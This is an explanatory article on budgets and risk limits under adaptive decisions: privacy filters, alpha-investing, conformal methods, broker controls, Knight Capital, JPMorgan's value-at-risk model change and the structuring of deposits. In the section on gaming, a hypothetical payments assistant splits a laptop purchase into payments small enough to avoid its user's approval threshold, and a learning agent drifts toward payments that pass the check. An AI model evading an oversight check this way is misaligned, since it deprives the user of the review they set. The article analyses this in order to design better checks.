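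Hammond proved that, under mild conditions that Gul and Lantto set out, an agent can follow consequentialism and also stick to its best overall plan only if it maximises expected utility. A limit on the probability of harm doesn't fit that model. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a drone flies a mission, and the only route has a 2 percent crash risk. Before the toss, the risk is 1 percent, which the limit allows. If the mission goes ahead, the risk rises to 2 percent, which exceeds the limit, so a drone that considers only the future must refuse to fly.

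A penalty for crash risk does fit the model. The possible cancellation halves both the mission's expected benefit and its expected penalty, so the drone makes the same choice before and after the toss. With this penalty, the drone can also ignore the risk it survived in the first half, but the penalty alone doesn't keep the chance of a crash below 1 percent.

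## Error-rate and privacy budgets when each step depends on earlier results

A guarantee can fail when an agent uses earlier results to choose its next step or decide when to stop. Research on differential privacy gives the most precise account of what goes wrong.

### Privacy loss and its total

Suppose a hospital lets analysts ask how many of its patients have some condition, and adds random noise to each answer to protect the patients. The noise hides most of the effect of any one record, such as Anna's. The privacy loss of an answer measures what remains:

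$$\text{loss} = \ln \frac{\Pr(\text{answer, with Anna's record})}{\Pr(\text{answer, without it})} .$$

A query is ε-differentially private if the loss lies between −ε and ε for every possible answer and every patient. With ε = 0.1, Anna's record can make an answer at most 10.5 percent more likely.

The privacy losses from successive answers add up. After 100 queries at 0.1 each, the total is at most 10, so a set of answers could be up to about 22,000 times as likely with Anna's record as without it. The total reaches 10 only if every answer leaks as much as possible in the same direction, and usually the losses partly cancel. If each answer is a randomised yes or no, the loss is +0.1 about 52.5 percent of the time and −0.1 otherwise, so the total over 100 answers averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.

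The advanced composition theorem, which Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved in 2010, uses this cancellation. For *k* queries, the total loss stays within

$$k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1) + \varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)}$$

except with a small failure probability δ. For 100 queries at 0.1 and a δ of one in a million, this gives 1.05 + 5.26 ≈ 6.3 instead of 10. The factor of 22,000 falls to about 550.

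The theorem lets the analyst choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. But as Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) point out in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, the analyst must fix the number of queries and the ε of each one in advance. Someone exploring data can rarely do this, because they might keep asking until an answer looks interesting, or use a larger ε for a question that an earlier answer made important.

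### Why the moment of stopping matters

It does not work to let the analyst proceed freely and then apply the theorem to the queries actually made. For example, suppose each answer raises or lowers the total loss by one unit with equal probability, and the bound after *t* answers is 1.5√*t* units.

- After three answers the bound is 2.6 units. The loss exceeds it only if all three moves were upwards, which has a probability of 1/8, or 12.5 percent.
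- After six answers the bound is 3.7 units, and the loss exceeds it with a probability of 7/64, or 10.9 percent.
- An attacker who stops after three answers if the loss is above the bound, and otherwise continues to six, ends above it with a probability of 11/64, or 17.2 percent.

The failure probabilities are correct for someone who decides beforehand to ask three questions or six, but too low for someone who looks at the loss before deciding whether to stop. An attacker who knows the rest of the data can do this. Rogers and colleagues use such an attacker, who stops when the loss is high, to prove that the sharper formula can't in general be applied to the privacy budget actually used.

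Adding up the ε values still limits total privacy loss when the analyst chooses each step based on earlier answers. The privacy loss from each step is at most its ε whatever the answer, so the total is at most the sum of the ε values on whichever path the analyst takes. A running balance that deducts each ε from 10 is therefore safe even if the analyst changes the plan after every answer.

### Filters and odometers

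Rogers and colleagues define two tools for analysts who don't fix their plans in advance. A **privacy filter** starts with a total budget and stops the analysis before a query could push the privacy loss over that budget. A **privacy odometer** has no budget and instead reports an upper bound on the loss so far. With high probability, all of its readings must be correct.

Filters can be tighter than odometers because a filter's guarantee only has to hold for one number, the budget, while an odometer's has to hold whenever the analyst might stop and quote its reading. Rogers and colleagues found filters that match advanced composition up to constant factors, and proved that odometers must sometimes be worse by a factor that grows very slowly with the size of the database. They add that this gap disappears at the very small failure probabilities that privacy applications normally use.

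The constant factors still mattered in practice. For 100 queries at 0.1 each, the 2016 filter needs a budget of about 8.7, not much less than the 10 required by simple addition. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2023) removed almost all of this overhead.

| Method, at a failure probability of one in a million | Bound for 100 queries at 0.1 | May the analyst change the plan? |
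|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 10 | Yes |
| Advanced composition, as above | 6.3 | No |
| Filter from 2016 | 8.7 | Yes |
| Filter from 2023 | 5.8 | Yes |
| Odometer from 2023, tuned for this point | 6.2 | Yes, and no budget is needed |

The 2023 filter and a newer version of advanced composition for fixed plans both give 5.8, so the filter lets the analyst adapt without increasing this figure.

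The check keeps a running balance and deducts the square of each query's ε. With a budget of 5.8, the squares can total at most 1, which allows 100 queries at ε = 0.1, 25 at 0.2 or 400 at 0.05. An analyst who has made 50 queries at 0.1 has half the balance left and can then choose between 12 precise queries at 0.2 and 200 rough ones at 0.05.

Whitehouse and colleagues also constructed three families of odometers. None is tightest at all times, because a bound that is tight early has to be looser later.

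Abuah, Silence and colleagues (2021) built filters and odometers into DDUO, a Python library that tracks a program's privacy cost as it runs. They assume an "honest but fallible" programmer, since malicious code could bypass the monitor and read the data directly.

### When every path fits the budget but the choice between them does not

A single ε describes a query's privacy loss only crudely, so modern accounting methods use the whole distribution of the loss. This gives exact totals for plans fixed in advance and so permits more queries. In 2026 two groups independently proved that the obvious filter, which adds up these distributions for the queries made so far and halts when the total exceeds the budget, can fail.

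Suppose an attacker wants to guess whether Anna is in the data and starts with even odds. The first query points to the right answer 60 percent of the time. The attacker may then make one more:

- Query X proves that Anna is in the data half the time when she is, and otherwise reveals nothing.
- Query Y proves that she is absent half the time when she is, and otherwise reveals nothing.

An attacker who always uses X as the second query guesses correctly 75 percent of the time, as does one who always uses Y. An attacker who uses Y when the first answer suggests that Anna is present, and X when it suggests that she is absent, is right 80 percent of the time, because the second query can then expose a wrong first impression. A filter with a limit of 75 percent would pass either sequence of queries, because it checks the queries made and not the rule that selected them.

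*Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, apart from some unusual queries, the exact filter is safe for every budget only if all combinations of the permitted queries can be ranked from less to more revealing. X and Y can't be ranked, since each is more useful in a different situation. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (Tran, Koskela and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with the subsampled Gaussian mechanism, the main tool for training machine-learning models on private data, so the problem also arises with queries used in practice.

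For a broad class of queries, Regehr and colleagues prove that the guarantee weakens by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. To repair it, they keep a remaining budget and update it so that the new budget and the query together never exceed the old budget. When each query is small compared with the budget, one filter of this type permits on average about 57 percent more simple queries than its predecessor, which is as many as a fixed plan would allow.

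### Alpha-investing

Privacy budgets limit a total, while statisticians who test many hypotheses often limit a ratio. In their work too, each step may depend on earlier results.

Suppose a company tests changes to its website one at a time and adopts each change that passes. The level of a test is the probability that a useless change passes. An adopted change is a "discovery", and a useless adopted change is a "false discovery". The company wants at most about 5 percent of its discoveries to be false.

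It could divide a 5 percent chance of any false discovery into shrinking shares, as for an unknown number of risky actions, but the later tests would then be too strict to find anything. Foster and Stine proposed alpha-investing in 2008 as a less severe method. Aharoni and Rosset (2013), in *Generalized Alpha Investing*, set out its rule for updating the balance, called wealth:

$$W_j = \begin{cases} W_{j-1} - \dfrac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j} & \text{if test } j \text{ finds nothing,}\\[2ex] W_{j-1} + \omega & \text{if test } j \text{ makes a discovery.} \end{cases}$$

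Here $\alpha_j$ is the level of test *j*, and the reward ω is at most the target rate. The company can't choose a level that could take the wealth below zero. With a target of 5 percent, the usual starting wealth is 0.0475.

| Test | Level | Result | Change in wealth | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 percent | Nothing | −0.0101 | 0.0374 |
| 2 | 1 percent | Nothing | −0.0101 | 0.0273 |
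| 3 | 1 percent | Discovery | +0.05 | 0.0773 |
| 4 | 3 percent | Nothing | −0.0309 | 0.0464 |

Without the discovery, the company could not have run the fourth test at that level. The reward is justified because the limit applies to the ratio of false discoveries to all discoveries, so each additional discovery allows another 0.05 false discoveries.

Several parties can share the same wealth. Aharoni and Rosset apply a variant to public databases that many research teams use independently. The database sets the significance level of every test, so the teams can't each spend a full allowance. Users share the cost of collecting more data so that later tests can still detect real effects.

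The original rule controls the expected number of false discoveries divided by the sum of the expected number of all discoveries and a small constant. This ratio can be low even when many runs go badly. If half of all runs make one discovery, which is false, and the others make 99 true ones, the expected numbers are 0.5 and 50, a ratio of about 1 percent, but the average share of false discoveries per run is 50 percent. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) notes that alpha-investing has no general guarantee for this average share. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues prove such a guarantee for an improved family of rules in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017), provided that the tests are independent and that earlier discoveries never make later levels stricter.

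### Wealth from easy tests, and wealth that runs out

Ramdas and colleagues also give a simpler rule, under which the levels used so far may add up to at most 5 percent of the number of discoveries, with zero discoveries counted as one. The sum of the levels is a cautious estimate of how many false discoveries the company has made.

Suppose the company first tests 40 obvious improvements at a level of 0.1 percent each, and all of them pass. It has used 0.04 of its allowance, which is 0.05 × 40 = 2. It then tests 19 doubtful changes, all of them useless, at a level of 10 percent each. This uses another 1.9, which keeps the total within the allowance. On average 1.9 useless changes pass, so only about 4.5 percent of all discoveries are false, but every discovery in the second batch is false.

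Ramdas and colleagues call this "piggybacking", because later tests rely on the success of earlier ones. It can happen without bad intent. A company may build up wealth in a good period and not notice when its new ideas stop working.

The opposite failure is "alpha-death". If the company starts with 0.0475, risks half its remaining wealth on each test and finds nothing in ten tests, it has less than 0.00005 left. It must then test the next change at a significance level of about 0.002 percent, so it would miss most real improvements from then on.

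Both problems arise because the rule counts old discoveries as much as new ones. Ramdas and colleagues propose giving each discovery, true or false, a weight that shrinks with every later test. If the weight falls by a tenth each time, the 40 early successes count as fewer than ten discoveries when the last one occurs, and as fewer still after each later test. The rule would then allow the company only three of the 19 doubtful tests if none of them produced a discovery.

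Forgetting also lets the company recover from alpha-death. The company stops testing until its past tests carry little enough weight, then restarts with its initial wealth. As with a spending limit that resets, the protection covers only the recent record. A company whose ideas are all useless could restart repeatedly, and every discovery it eventually made would be false.

### Adaptive conformal inference

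In alpha-investing, the company never learns for certain which discoveries were false. A system that finds out after each step whether it made a mistake can correct itself. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) uses this feedback to control how often a predicted range misses the true value.

A budget system could use the method to decide how much to reserve for each model call if it can tolerate an overrun on 10 percent of calls. It starts by reserving the 90th percentile of recent costs. More generally, it reserves the percentile 1 − $\alpha_t$, and updates $\alpha_t$ after each call:

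$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(0.1 - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the call cost more than its reservation and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.005, an overrun lowers $\alpha_t$ from 10 to 9.55 percent, so the next reservation is slightly larger. A call within its reservation raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.05 percentage points. Nine such calls cancel one overrun, so the threshold stays in balance when one call in ten overruns.

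The guarantee needs no assumption about the costs. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the system reserves an unlimited amount and can't overrun, which pushes $\alpha_t$ back up. If it rises above one, the system reserves nothing and every call overruns. So $\alpha_t$ can't drift away, and after *T* calls the share of overruns differs from 10 percent by at most

$$\frac{0.9 + 0.005}{0.005\,T} = \frac{181}{T} .$$

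After 1,000 calls the overrun rate could still be as high as 28 percent. After 10,000 it is at most 11.8 percent.

In practice the method often does better than this worst case. Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of 12 stocks and measured the error rate over two-year periods. With adaptive ranges, the error rate stayed close to the 10 percent target, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when ranges with a fixed setting missed it badly.

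However, no single step has a guarantee. A system that reserves an unlimited amount nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time overruns exactly 10 percent of the time, but its reservations are useless. A system could also meet the limit while overrunning on the most expensive tenth of calls.

Controlling the long-run rate too tightly can make individual steps worse. Suppose a system reserves the correct amount for every call, so that each has exactly a 10 percent chance of an overrun. Over 10,000 calls, the expected number of overruns is 1,000, but chance alone would typically move the count by about 30. If the count must always stay within 10 of its target, the system has to reserve too much after more overruns than expected and too little after fewer.

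*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) identifies how tight a limit on errors can be before enforcing it makes mistakes in the individual thresholds accumulate at a faster rate. Enforcement does not increase this rate if the permitted deviation in the number of errors grows at least as fast as √*T*. A tighter limit forces the system to keep departing from the correct thresholds. If the permitted deviation is constant, the total of these departures grows in proportion to *T*, so the system never settles on the correct thresholds.

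They use an ordinary prediction method, which learns the threshold from past data, and override it only when the next result could break the long-run limit. They show that the extra loss arises only if the limit is tight in both directions. A designer who cares only about too many errors can therefore avoid this loss by setting a strict upper limit and a loose lower one.

### Diluting an error rate with easy cases

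Piggybacking is one instance of the general weakness of ratio limits, that harmless actions make room for bad ones.

Suppose the payments assistant makes 100 difficult payments and gets 20 of them wrong. Its error rate is 20 percent, and the limit is 5 percent. If it also makes 300 trivial transfers between the user's own accounts without a mistake, the rate falls to 20/400 = 5 percent, which meets the limit, although the same 20 payments went wrong. In general, *h* hard cases with an error rate *p* meet a lower limit *r* once the agent adds

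$$e = h\left(\frac{p}{r} - 1\right)$$

easy cases without errors.

Dilution can also happen unnoticed when a system chooses which cases to take on. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes a method that limits the error rate among the answers a language model gives by withholding uncertain ones. A system with a 5 percent limit could answer 900 easy questions with 9 errors and 100 hard ones with 40 errors. The overall error rate would be 4.9 percent, but 40 percent of the answers to hard questions would be wrong.

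A designer can set a separate limit for each type of case, though each type then needs enough cases for a reliable estimate. Alternatively, the designer can weight cases by importance. Ramdas and colleagues extend their rules this way, so that an unimportant discovery earns little wealth. If the 100 difficult payments are for 500 dollars each, the 300 transfers are for one dollar each and cases are weighted by amount, the assistant's error rate is 10,000/50,300, or 19.9 percent, which the trivial transfers barely lower. The designer has to set each weight before seeing the result, because weights chosen afterward could hide the errors.

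### Conformal methods for language-model agents

Researchers have begun to apply conformal methods to whole agent runs. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) analyses the record of a run and identifies a block of consecutive steps that contains the decisive error with a chosen probability, so that software can return the agent to an earlier state. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) considers a tester with a limited budget who decides how long to let each run continue. That decision determines which outcomes the tester sees, so the method adjusts the decision and the predictive bound together.

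The basic conformal guarantee assumes cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Steps within one run usually aren't, because an early mistake affects the steps after it. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) acknowledges this for a system that decides at each step whether a small model should continue or hand over to a larger one. The system adjusts its confidence scores to be accurate on average over a set of test cases, which doesn't bound the chance of a wrong decision at any particular step.

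## Risk limits on trading

Trading software can send more than a thousand orders a second, so a person watching the total exposure may react too late. If a faulty program keeps repeating an order for 300 shares at $20, it can send 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gave this example in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, the 2010 release that adopted Rule 15c3-5. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check each electronic order automatically before it reaches the market.

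### How a broker checks an order

The broker sets in advance a credit threshold that limits each customer's exposure and a capital threshold that limits the broker's trading for its own account. Under the rule, the broker chooses the amounts but must be able to justify them from the customer's finances and trading history.

The broker checks each new order against a running total of the customer's completed trades and open orders. Suppose a customer has a limit of 1,000,000 dollars, with 700,000 in completed trades and 200,000 in open orders. A new order for 150,000 would bring the total to 1,050,000, so the broker must reject it. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) rule out sending such an order and immediately cancelling it ("chase and cancel"), because the exchange might fill the order before the cancellation arrives.

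Open orders count toward the limit for the same reason that a budget system reserves money for a model call before the cost is known. One commenter asked the SEC to count only completed trades, but the SEC refused because exposure can build up too quickly.

However, traders using some strategies expect most of their orders to go unfilled, so the SEC lets brokers discount open orders by the likelihood that they will be filled. If a broker's model estimates a 10 percent likelihood, the open orders in the example count as 20,000 dollars and the new one as 15,000. The total is 735,000 and the order passes, although actual exposure would reach 1,050,000 if every order were filled. The discount in effect turns a hard cap into a limit on expected exposure. The discount is least reliable when prices fall suddenly, because many buy orders can be filled at once. The SEC expects brokers to keep checking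 whether their models are accurate.

Brokers may also split a customer's limit into fixed amounts, one for each exchange. A customer with a $1,000,000 limit and access to five exchanges could get $200,000 at each. The broker can't move unused amounts to another exchange, so a customer who trades at only one exchange can use only a fifth of the limit.

An exposure limit doesn't catch every error. Someone who wants to buy 2,000 shares at 2 dollars might enter 2 shares at 2,000 dollars. Both orders are worth 4,000 dollars, so they use the same amount of the limit. The rule therefore also requires brokers to block orders that have an implausible price or size or that look like duplicates.

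After a threshold has blocked an order, the broker may raise the threshold if the circumstances justify this, but has to record the reasons. Matrix Executions (2022), a broker, rejects any order that would increase a client's total once the client has reached their daily limit, and restores the limit overnight.

Some brokers still get these basics wrong. The *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, which supervises American brokers, lists firms that set thresholds at unreasonable levels or had no proper procedure for approving and reversing temporary increases. Others relied on separate control systems without considering the total across them.

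### What failed at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars from about 45 minutes of unintended trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the problem to a running balance that had stopped working.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the market. An old function in the router had counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the old function.

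In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers in Knight's order router but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the server kept sending small orders even after the customers' orders were complete. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares while handling 212 customer orders.

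Checks on individual orders were poorly suited to stopping the faulty router, because the average trade was only about 100 shares and the harm came from the number of trades. A limit on the total could have stopped the router whatever the cause of the fault.

Knight's unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a position limit of $2 million, but nothing connected that limit to the router. By the end, Knight owned $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and had sold short $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. If these positions grew at an even pace, they passed the limit in about one second.

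A limit on one account can stop a faulty router sooner than a limit on the whole firm. At the router's pace, an automatic firm-wide cap of 500 million dollars would have taken more than three minutes to stop it. The account's limit could be much lower because it normally held only leftover positions. Subtracting the short positions from the long ones would also have hidden most of the problem, since the difference was only 350 million dollars.

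Knight relied on people to notice a breach. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after trades were made, and fell behind when trading was heavy. It did not display the limits or send automatic alerts. Senior staff saw the account growing but couldn't quickly tell why. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

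Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these did not count open orders. Knight also received 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened that morning, but nobody acted on them. The firm agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Position, stop-loss and value-at-risk limits

A bank that trades with its own money usually sets several layers of limits on each trading desk and additional limits on the whole firm.

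**Position limits** cap the size of a holding, for example at 50 million dollars of one company's bonds, and software can check them before each trade. But 50 million dollars of short-term government debt is much safer than the same amount of shares, so banks also limit sensitivities, such as the loss from a rise of 0.01 percentage points in interest rates.

**Stop-loss limits** set a maximum loss for a day or a month. A trader who reaches the limit has to reduce the position or stop trading. The limit needs no model, but it takes effect only after the loss, and a sudden price move can push the loss past it. If a trader with a stop-loss limit of 1 million dollars holds 20 million dollars of shares that fall 15 percent overnight, the loss is already 3 million dollars by the time anyone can sell.

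**Value-at-risk limits** cap the loss that a portfolio is expected to exceed on only, say, 5 percent of days. They express the risk of shares, bonds and currencies in one number, but it is a model's estimate. Banks commonly calculate it once a day for the whole portfolio, so a morning trade may not show up in the figure until the next day.

### Why desk limits don't add up to the firm's limit

Suppose one desk at a bank owns $100 million of a company's shares and another has sold short the same amount. Each desk has a value at risk of $5 million, but the bank's is zero because every gain on one desk is a loss on the other.

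If the second desk closes its position, its own risk falls to zero and the bank's rises to 5 million. A check on the desk's risk alone would always allow this trade. If the desk were at its limit, the same check would block a trade that restored the hedge, even though it would reduce the bank's risk.

Most positions neither cancel out completely nor move exactly together. If the results of two desks follow a joint normal distribution with an average of zero, their combined value at risk is

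$$V = \sqrt{V_1^2 + V_2^2 + 2\rho V_1 V_2},$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the desks' own figures and ρ is the correlation between their results. It runs from −1 for positions that offset each other to 1 for positions that move together.

If four desks each have a value at risk of 10 million dollars, the bank's value at risk is 20 million when the desks are independent and 40 million when they move together. A bank with a firm-wide limit of 20 million could give each desk a limit of 5 million, which is safe under this model even if the desks move together. But if the desks were independent, the bank would never use more than half of its limit. Banks therefore often let desk limits add up to more than the firm's limit.

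That choice depends on an estimate of how the desks' gains and losses move together, and correlations often rise in a crisis, when many investors sell at once. All four desks could then stay within their limits of 10 million while the bank's total risk reached twice the bank's limit. The bank therefore needs a separate check on the combined portfolio.

The firm's value at risk can exceed the sum of the desks' values at risk, as in the earlier example of two actions that each have a 4 percent chance of loss. The sum of the desks' expected shortfalls, which are their average losses in the worst cases, is a safe upper bound for the firm.

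### JPMorgan's new model in January 2012

Changing the model can have the same effect as raising the limit. The best-documented case is JPMorgan's chief investment office. The office invested the bank's spare deposits and held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts.

A US Senate subcommittee reported in March 2013 that JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office exceeded its value-at-risk limit of $95 million in January 2012 and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The bank temporarily raised the firm-wide limit to $140 million. Its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) explains that it did so because it expected a new model to produce a lower figure.

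The new model took effect at the end of January and cut the office's measured risk from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach. The office kept enlarging its positions. The face value of the credit portfolio rose from about $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that the bank's own inquiry found an error in a spreadsheet formula that lowered the measured risk. To calculate how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet divided the difference between the old and new rates by their sum instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8 percent, instead of 10/105, or 9.5 percent. According to the inquiry, this probably halved the estimated volatility. The new model also differed from the old one in other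 ways, so the error may not explain the whole drop in measured risk.

In May 2012 the bank returned to the old model and revised the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

### Who controls the measurement

The office had developed the new model itself, and its staff entered data by hand. A separate group at the bank reviewed and approved the model, but the office was over its limit at the time and so had a strong reason to want quick approval.

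Replacing a model can be legitimate. A bank has to be able to correct a bad model, and the office's analysts believed that the old one overstated the risk. But when measured risk falls, the same limit allows larger positions. If measured risk grows in proportion to the size of the portfolio, then with a measured risk of $66 million and a limit of $95 million, the office could have made its portfolio 44 percent larger. Under the old model, the larger portfolio's measured risk would have been $190 million, twice the limit.

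A bank could prevent this by adjusting the limit whenever it changes the model. It would run both models on the same portfolio and scale the limit by the ratio of the results. Here the limit would have fallen from 95 million dollars to 47.5 million, and the office would still have exceeded it at 66 million. Management could then decide separately whether better information justified a larger portfolio.

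Limits that use different measurements also help, but only if someone enforces them. The office breached its various risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, according to the Senate report. In late February, another of the bank's risk measures indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. Management dismissed that result, which turned out to be close to the actual loss.

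Rule 15c3-5 deals with part of this problem by requiring brokers to keep direct and exclusive control of the checks on customers' financial exposure. A broker may buy the software from someone else, but the supplier must be independent of the customer. When a broker trades for itself, the same firm takes the risk, sets the threshold and measures the exposure, so those roles have to be separated inside the firm.

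### How a value-at-risk limit can increase extreme losses

A value-at-risk limit can encourage larger losses in the worst cases, even when the model is accurate and the limit is strictly enforced. Suleyman Basak and Alexander Shapiro proved this in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001) for a trader who can choose how gains and losses fall across outcomes.

In an invented example, a trader starts with $100 million and faces three possible outcomes. For each outcome, the trader can buy any number of contracts that pay a dollar if it occurs and nothing otherwise. Contracts for bad outcomes are expensive relative to their probability, because other investors most need money when those outcomes occur. The trader maximises the average logarithm of final wealth, a standard way to represent someone who dislikes large losses.

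| Outcome | Probability | Price of a dollar in that outcome | Result without a limit | With a value-at-risk limit of 10 million | With an expected-shortfall limit of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 76 percent | 50 cents | +52 million | +21.6 million | +10 million |
| Bad | 20 percent | 40 cents | −50 million | −10 million | −10 million |
| Crash | 4 percent | 10 cents | −60 million | −68 million | −10 million |

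The value-at-risk limit requires the loss to be at most 10 million dollars in at least 95 percent of cases. The good and bad outcomes together make up 96 percent, so the trader only has to reduce the loss in the bad one. This costs 16 million dollars, which the trader covers by accepting less in the good outcome and letting the loss in a crash grow from 60 million to 68 million.

A limit on expected shortfall covers the crash too. At the 95 percent level, the worst 5 percent of cases are the 4 percent with a crash and 1 percent with a bad outcome. The trader under the value-at-risk limit loses an average of 56.4 million dollars in those cases. To reduce that average to 10 million, the trader has to buy protection against the crash, and the best choice is then to lose 10 million in both outcomes.

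### What the result assumes

Basak and Shapiro assume that the trader can trade continuously without costs and create any pattern of gains and losses that the budget allows. Real traders have less freedom, although options let them approximate such patterns. The model also applies the limit only to the result at the end of a fixed period, judged once at the start.

The result depends on the last assumption. In *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* (2008), Domenico Cuoco, Hua He and Sergei Isaenko studied a trader whose value at risk must stay within the limit each time the bank recalculates it from the current portfolio. They found that such a trader always takes less risk than one without a limit, and that extreme losses become less likely. Their model is closer to how banks use desk limits. The perverse incentive is therefore a stronger objection to a limit judged once at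 the start than to one enforced daily.

Expected shortfall removes the incentive in the example, which has only one kind of crash, but it may not when crashes vary in severity. A trader can then meet a limit on the average loss by buying protection against milder crashes and accepting larger losses in the most extreme ones, where protection costs most. In *Risk Management with Weighted VaR* (2018), Pengyu Wei showed that expected-shortfall limits can therefore also lead to larger losses when losses occur.

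Basak and Shapiro's alternative avoids this by weighting each loss by the market price of protection against it. Losses in the most extreme outcomes then count more, and a trader under this limit loses less in those outcomes than a trader with no limit.

### Bank rules in 2026

In 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, decided to change the models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against trading losses. It replaced value at risk at the 99 percent level with expected shortfall at 97.5 percent. If losses follow a normal distribution, the two measures are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. Expected shortfall is higher if extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution predicts.

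Value at risk remains in the standard as a test of the models because it is easy to check. Losses should exceed a 99 percent value at risk on about two or three trading days a year. If a desk's losses exceed it more than 12 times in a year, the bank can no longer use its own model for that desk. Expected shortfall is harder to check because it is an average over rare losses, and a year of data contains few of them.

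Canada and Japan began to apply the change in 2024. The European Union postponed it to January 2027. Britain will apply most of its new trading rules then too, but has delayed the part on banks' own models until January 2028. American regulators proposed the change in 2023 but began to revise the proposal after strong opposition from banks.

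## Gaming near the limit

Gaming means meeting a check while defeating the purpose of the limit behind it. For example, a trader can meet a value-at-risk limit by accepting a larger loss in a crash. This breaks no rule, but the bank set the limit to prevent large losses.

An agent can use its whole allowance without gaming the limit. If the payments assistant has a daily limit of 1,000 dollars and pays 1,000 dollars of genuine bills, it does what the user agreed to.

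Whether splitting a payment counts as gaming a limit depends on why the limit exists. Suppose the assistant needs approval for any payment above 500 dollars, and it buys a 1,200-dollar laptop in three payments of 400 dollars. If the user set the threshold to review large purchases, the split avoids that review. If the user set it only because the bank charges a fee on larger payments, the split is what the user wants.

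Gaming in this sense doesn't require a bad motive. An agent that learns by trial and error may settle on small payments because they pass the check. The limit fails in the same way whether or not the agent intended to evade it, although intent usually matters in law.

### Splitting one action into several

American banks must report cash transactions above 10,000 dollars to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that tracks financial crime. The reports help investigators trace criminal money, but they don't limit how much customers may deposit. Someone who splits a large sum into smaller deposits to avoid a report commits the offence of structuring. Structuring is one of the suspected crimes that banks report most often, according to *Appendix G* of the FFIEC's manual for American bank examiners.

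Two rules make gaming near the limit harder. The first, in eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, treats several cash transactions as one if the bank knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than 10,000 dollars in a business day. The total covers all of the bank's domestic branches, but cash paid in and cash taken out are counted separately. Weekend deposits count towards the next business day, so deposits of 4,000 dollars each on Saturday, Sunday and Monday total 12,000 dollars on Monday and trigger a report.

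This rule works only if someone can see all the parts. FinCEN considered a customer who, on one day, gave two agents of the same money-transfer company a total of more than 10,000 dollars in cash for the same recipient. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both and could have found the total by checking its combined records.

The second rule bans structuring, including cases the daily total misses. It applies to transactions of any size, at any number of banks and on any number of days, if the person's purpose is to avoid the report. A computer can't determine that purpose from the deposits. FFIEC gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday. The bank should not assume that this is structuring, because a shop might take in that much cash. It may have to look at the account's history and other information about the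 customer.

Purpose is also hard to prove in court. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to show the defendant knew structuring was illegal. The Department of Justice describes the ruling as a serious setback because agents had generally not collected such evidence in closed investigations. Congress removed the requirement later that year, but prosecutors must still prove that the person meant to avoid the report.

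A running balance resists splitting better than a test of each action's size, because three payments of 400 dollars use up as much of the balance as one payment of 1,200. Splitting gets around it only if some of the parts are counted under another account, agent or period.

The remedy for checks on single actions is to link related actions. The assistant's check could add up all payments to the same seller within a week and require approval once the total exceeds 500 dollars. That would catch the laptop, but also three ordinary grocery orders of 200 dollars each.

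False alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose 1,000 bank customers each make two deposits just below the threshold in one week, and 50 of them do so to avoid a report. A rule that flags every such pair finds all 50, along with 950 people who have done nothing wrong. If each review takes half an hour, the bank spends 500 hours, or ten hours for every real case.

### Haste before a reset

If an allowance expires at the end of a period, an agent with some of it left has a reason to use it on almost anything. Unused allowance is normally worth saving because the agent could use it for something better later. Just before it expires, saving it has no value, so a check that weighs an action's benefit against the value of saving the allowance will approve any action with some benefit.

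Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, studied purchases by the US federal government, where many budgets expire at the end of the fiscal year. Spending in the last week was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, or almost 9 percent of the year's purchases. Information technology projects from the year's end also had substantially lower quality ratings than other projects.

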